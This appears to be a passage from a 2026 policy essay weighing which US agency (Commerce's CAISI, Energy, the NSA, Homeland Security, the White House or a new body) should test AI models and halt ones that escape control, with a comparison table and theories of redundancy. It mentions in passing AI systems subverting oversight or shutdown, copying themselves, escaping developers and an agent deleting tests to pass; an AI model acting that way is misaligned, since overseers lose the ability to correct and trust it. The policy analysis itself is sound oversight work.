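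The SAFE AI Act goes further. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external use. CAISI could require a company to keep people in charge of its AI research and limit how fast its models' capabilities grow. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against others. Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

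Many safety groups would prefer this approach. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they urged senators to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have each large developer write its own safety framework, subject to minimum requirements from the under secretary. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release but rely on outside organisations for testing.

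Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that it also covers models that escape their developers' control and uses almost the same thresholds for deaths and damage. Commerce could halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend one. These limits would protect any developer from arbitrary orders, and would have helped Anthropic in June, when Commerce forced it to withdraw two models. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the laboratories could end up paying the evaluators. Anthropic replied that its proposals were sensible policies it had advocated openly since June.

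All of these bills would leave the decision to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Its record on chips shows how hard it is to both promote and restrict American technology. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to records released by a Republican committee chairman. Under the SAFE AI or FRONTIER bills, the commerce secretary would also have to decide whether to block an American company's most valuable product.

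### The Energy Department and its laboratories

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

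The bill defines loss of control broadly, to include a system that acts against its instructions, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, or subverts attempts to oversee it or shut it down. An agent that deletes software tests to get a passing result would arguably qualify. A broad definition helps testers look for early signs, but it would be a poor trigger for an emergency order because systems would meet it constantly.

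The main argument for the Department of Energy is its people and facilities. It oversees 17 national laboratories, some of which have the secure computers and weapons expertise that CAISI has to borrow. Horizon notes that NSPM-11 also requires the department to commission an AI "test range" for national security uses. Christopher Covino, one of the specialists whose views Rosen and O'Brien collected, thinks the laboratories should lead testing of AI for power grids and similar systems.

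The Department of Energy has less experience of working with AI companies on general-purpose models. It would also be better at testing models than at judging them neutrally, because it too has a dual role. It runs the Genesis Mission, which promotes AI in science, and it grew out of the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that kept developing nuclear power after Congress moved responsibility for safety elsewhere.

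### The NSA, with or without outside assessors

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would make the NSA's voluntary review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that before releasing a model, developers would have to give the agency access to it and information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model.

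Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace such reviews, and he is probably right about cyber attacks. But the reviews would check whether a model helps people with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which is misuse rather than loss of control. They would also take place just before release, which is too late for a model that escapes human control during development.

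The Federation of American Scientists sees another weakness in the existing voluntary scheme. The NSA helps set a classified threshold and then decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. A proposal in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would give the testing to federally funded research centres. These are non-profits, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that do long-term work for a government sponsor.

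The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the June executive order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Pentagon assigns it to a research centre.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps full records.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report saying whether the model exceeds the threshold, falls below it or remains undetermined.
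5. The NSA's director makes the final decision.

The federation suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It compares the arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors do the testing and officials accept or refuse the risk.

The centres could not take the developers' money, which makes them more independent of the industry than auditors hired by a company. They would be less independent of the government, since the Pentagon sponsors them and also contains the NSA. Their reports would also stay secret. The proposal would improve the NSA's decisions on cyber capability, but the benchmark would need rewriting before it was much use for assessing misalignment.

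### Homeland Security or the White House

The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to stop their systems. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that disobeyed an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

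The bill gives the clearest answer to who could stop an escaped system, and Homeland Security already includes CISA and FEMA. But it would probably not have covered the break-in that preceded it by less than two weeks. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, so a new model might not qualify. Congress could fix these gaps by removing a few clauses, but the department would still need people who can tell when a shutdown order is necessary.

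The main argument for moving CAISI to the White House is that an office there would have direct access to the president and could settle disputes between departments. Congress can give such an office legal duties, as it did when it created the National Cyber Director in 2021. But a White House office has few staff of its own, and the president would weigh its findings against other interests. Its power would depend on the president's concern about the risk, and it would be useless under a president who was indifferent. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to White House staff whose only job is to advise the president, so outsiders could struggle to find out what the office knew.

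### An agency built for the purpose

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down, which is close to a definition of loss of control.

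Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a National AI Charter Authority, modelled on the supervision of national banks. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the authority would manage federal testing, approve smaller AI companies and fund itself with charter fees. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress. The fees would spare the authority from competing for appropriations each year, but its income would depend on how well the industry it regulates does financially. Jayapal has published only a framework, which does not define an AI company.

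A new agency's mission would fit best, because Congress could write loss of control into its founding law without also requiring it to promote AI. But it would start without staff, computers or agreements with developers. Legal independence may protect it less than it protected earlier regulators, since Trump dismissed members of several independent commissions in 2025, including one from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

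| Option | Mission fit | Money | Technical staff | Access to models | Authority to act | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in Commerce | Good, but its parent promotes sales | Small; more proposed | Few but experienced | Agreements with leading developers | None today | Could be good; poor at present |
| Energy Department | Fair | Large, though not for this | Many scientists | Some, in classified settings | None today | Mixed |
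| NSA | Poor beyond cyber security | Classified | Many cyber experts | When companies volunteer | Selects covered models | Poor |
| White House office | Depends on the president | Small | Very few | Through other agencies | Mostly the president's | Poor |
| New agency | Best | Depends on Congress or fees | None at first | None at first | Whatever Congress grants | Could be the best |

In the short run, a larger CAISI with some of the SAFE AI Act's powers looks like the strongest candidate, because it could start with experienced staff and working relationships. The laboratories could do tests that need secrecy or large computers. In the longer run, the case for moving the regulator out of Commerce is strong, for the same reason Congress eventually separated nuclear safety from nuclear promotion.

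### Agencies designed by their opponents

Congress will bargain over the choice rather than fill in such a table. In "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989), the political scientist Terry Moe argued that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective". Groups that want an agency rarely have the votes to create it alone, so they must bargain with groups that don't want it. These opponents know they cannot always prevent the agency, so they ask for features that will hinder it, such as divided authority, slow procedures and easy appeals.

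The agency's supporters weaken it as well. They know that their opponents may one day run it, so they bind officials with detailed rules and deadlines. This can make the agency hard for opponents to misuse, but also hard for its own staff to run. In one of Moe's cases, workplace safety, Congress in 1970 gave one body the job of writing and enforcing the rules, a second the research and a third the appeals.

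The FRONTIER Act came out of such a bargain. LawAI recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an AI bill that overrode state laws. Trahan agreed after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Their bill would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers.

Several of its features look like Moe's concessions to opponents:

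- A provisional halt expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding.
- The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asks for one.
- Very large developers choose and retain the organisations that assess their safety, although the under secretary licenses those organisations.
- The under secretary may raise the computing threshold for covered models but may not lower it. If cheaper training methods produced dangerous models below the threshold, Congress would have to change the law.

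Other provisions guard against an administration that opposes the bill. The under secretary has 180 days to write the main rules. State attorneys general can receive incident reports and enforce the penalties, and Congress's auditors must report every year on whether the assessors are independent of the industry.

The election was a small test of Moe's theory. If the weak points came from a bargain, they should change once one side needs the other less. In November, Politico reported that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her new version would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. These changes fit Moe's account well, though the summer's incidents had also given Trahan new reasons to be strict.

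Some of the limits, though not the one-way threshold, have a better justification than Moe's theory suggests. A secretary who could shut down a company's main product indefinitely could use that power to punish a critic, and a federal judge had already found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was retaliation. An expiry date weakens the agency but also makes such abuse harder.

Congressional committees also have turf to protect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the original draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the drafters split it up. CAISI's funding went to the Science Committee, and the emergency powers went to Energy and Commerce. Congress could therefore pass one without the other, leaving an agency with money but no authority, or authority but no money. In November, some incoming committee leaders were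 lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take some of their jurisdiction.

### One owner or several

All these proposals assume that somebody should be in charge. The political scientist Martin Landau gave reasons to doubt this in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). He argued that overlapping agencies, which reformers usually treat as waste, can protect against failure. Engineers give an aircraft duplicate systems because any single part can fail. Similarly, if only one agency handles a task, the government has no backup when that agency makes a mistake.

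Events since May 2026 give him some support. Hugging Face stopped an attack that OpenAI had not recognised, an independent researcher found earlier probing, and state lawyers obtained information that federal officials had not published. If there were a single owner, an industry could also concentrate its lobbying on one office, or a president could close it, as the Trump administration did when it dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board.

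The FRONTIER Act's emergency order would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is risky because if the Commerce Secretary misjudged the danger or chose to ignore it, the NSA and Homeland Security could warn the Secretary but could not act on that ground themselves.

Overlap also has drawbacks. Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, later warned that several guards can be less vigilant than one, because each expects the others to notice an intruder. Giving more than one agency the authority to halt a model also creates problems that duplicate testing does not. Suppose two agencies work independently, and each misses one dangerous model in five and wrongly objects to one safe model in ten. If either can order a halt, only 4 per cent of dangerous models get through, but the agencies stop 19 per cent of safe ones. If both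 must agree, they stop only 1 per cent of safe models but miss 36 per cent of dangerous ones.

A single official who sees both results can do better than either fixed rule. That official might act on one warning if a model appears able to copy itself, and wait for a second if the danger is less urgent. The public would also know whom to blame, whereas after July no federal official had to explain why nobody in government had noticed the agents.

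The best arrangement is therefore probably several testers and one lead who answers for the decision. CAISI, the national laboratories and the NSA could each examine a model and report separately, so that one could catch what another missed. Congress could require a written explanation whenever the lead rejects a tester's recommendation to halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and Congress receives a copy of every emergency order. But Trahan's summary mentions no duty to tell Congress why the Secretary decided against issuing one.
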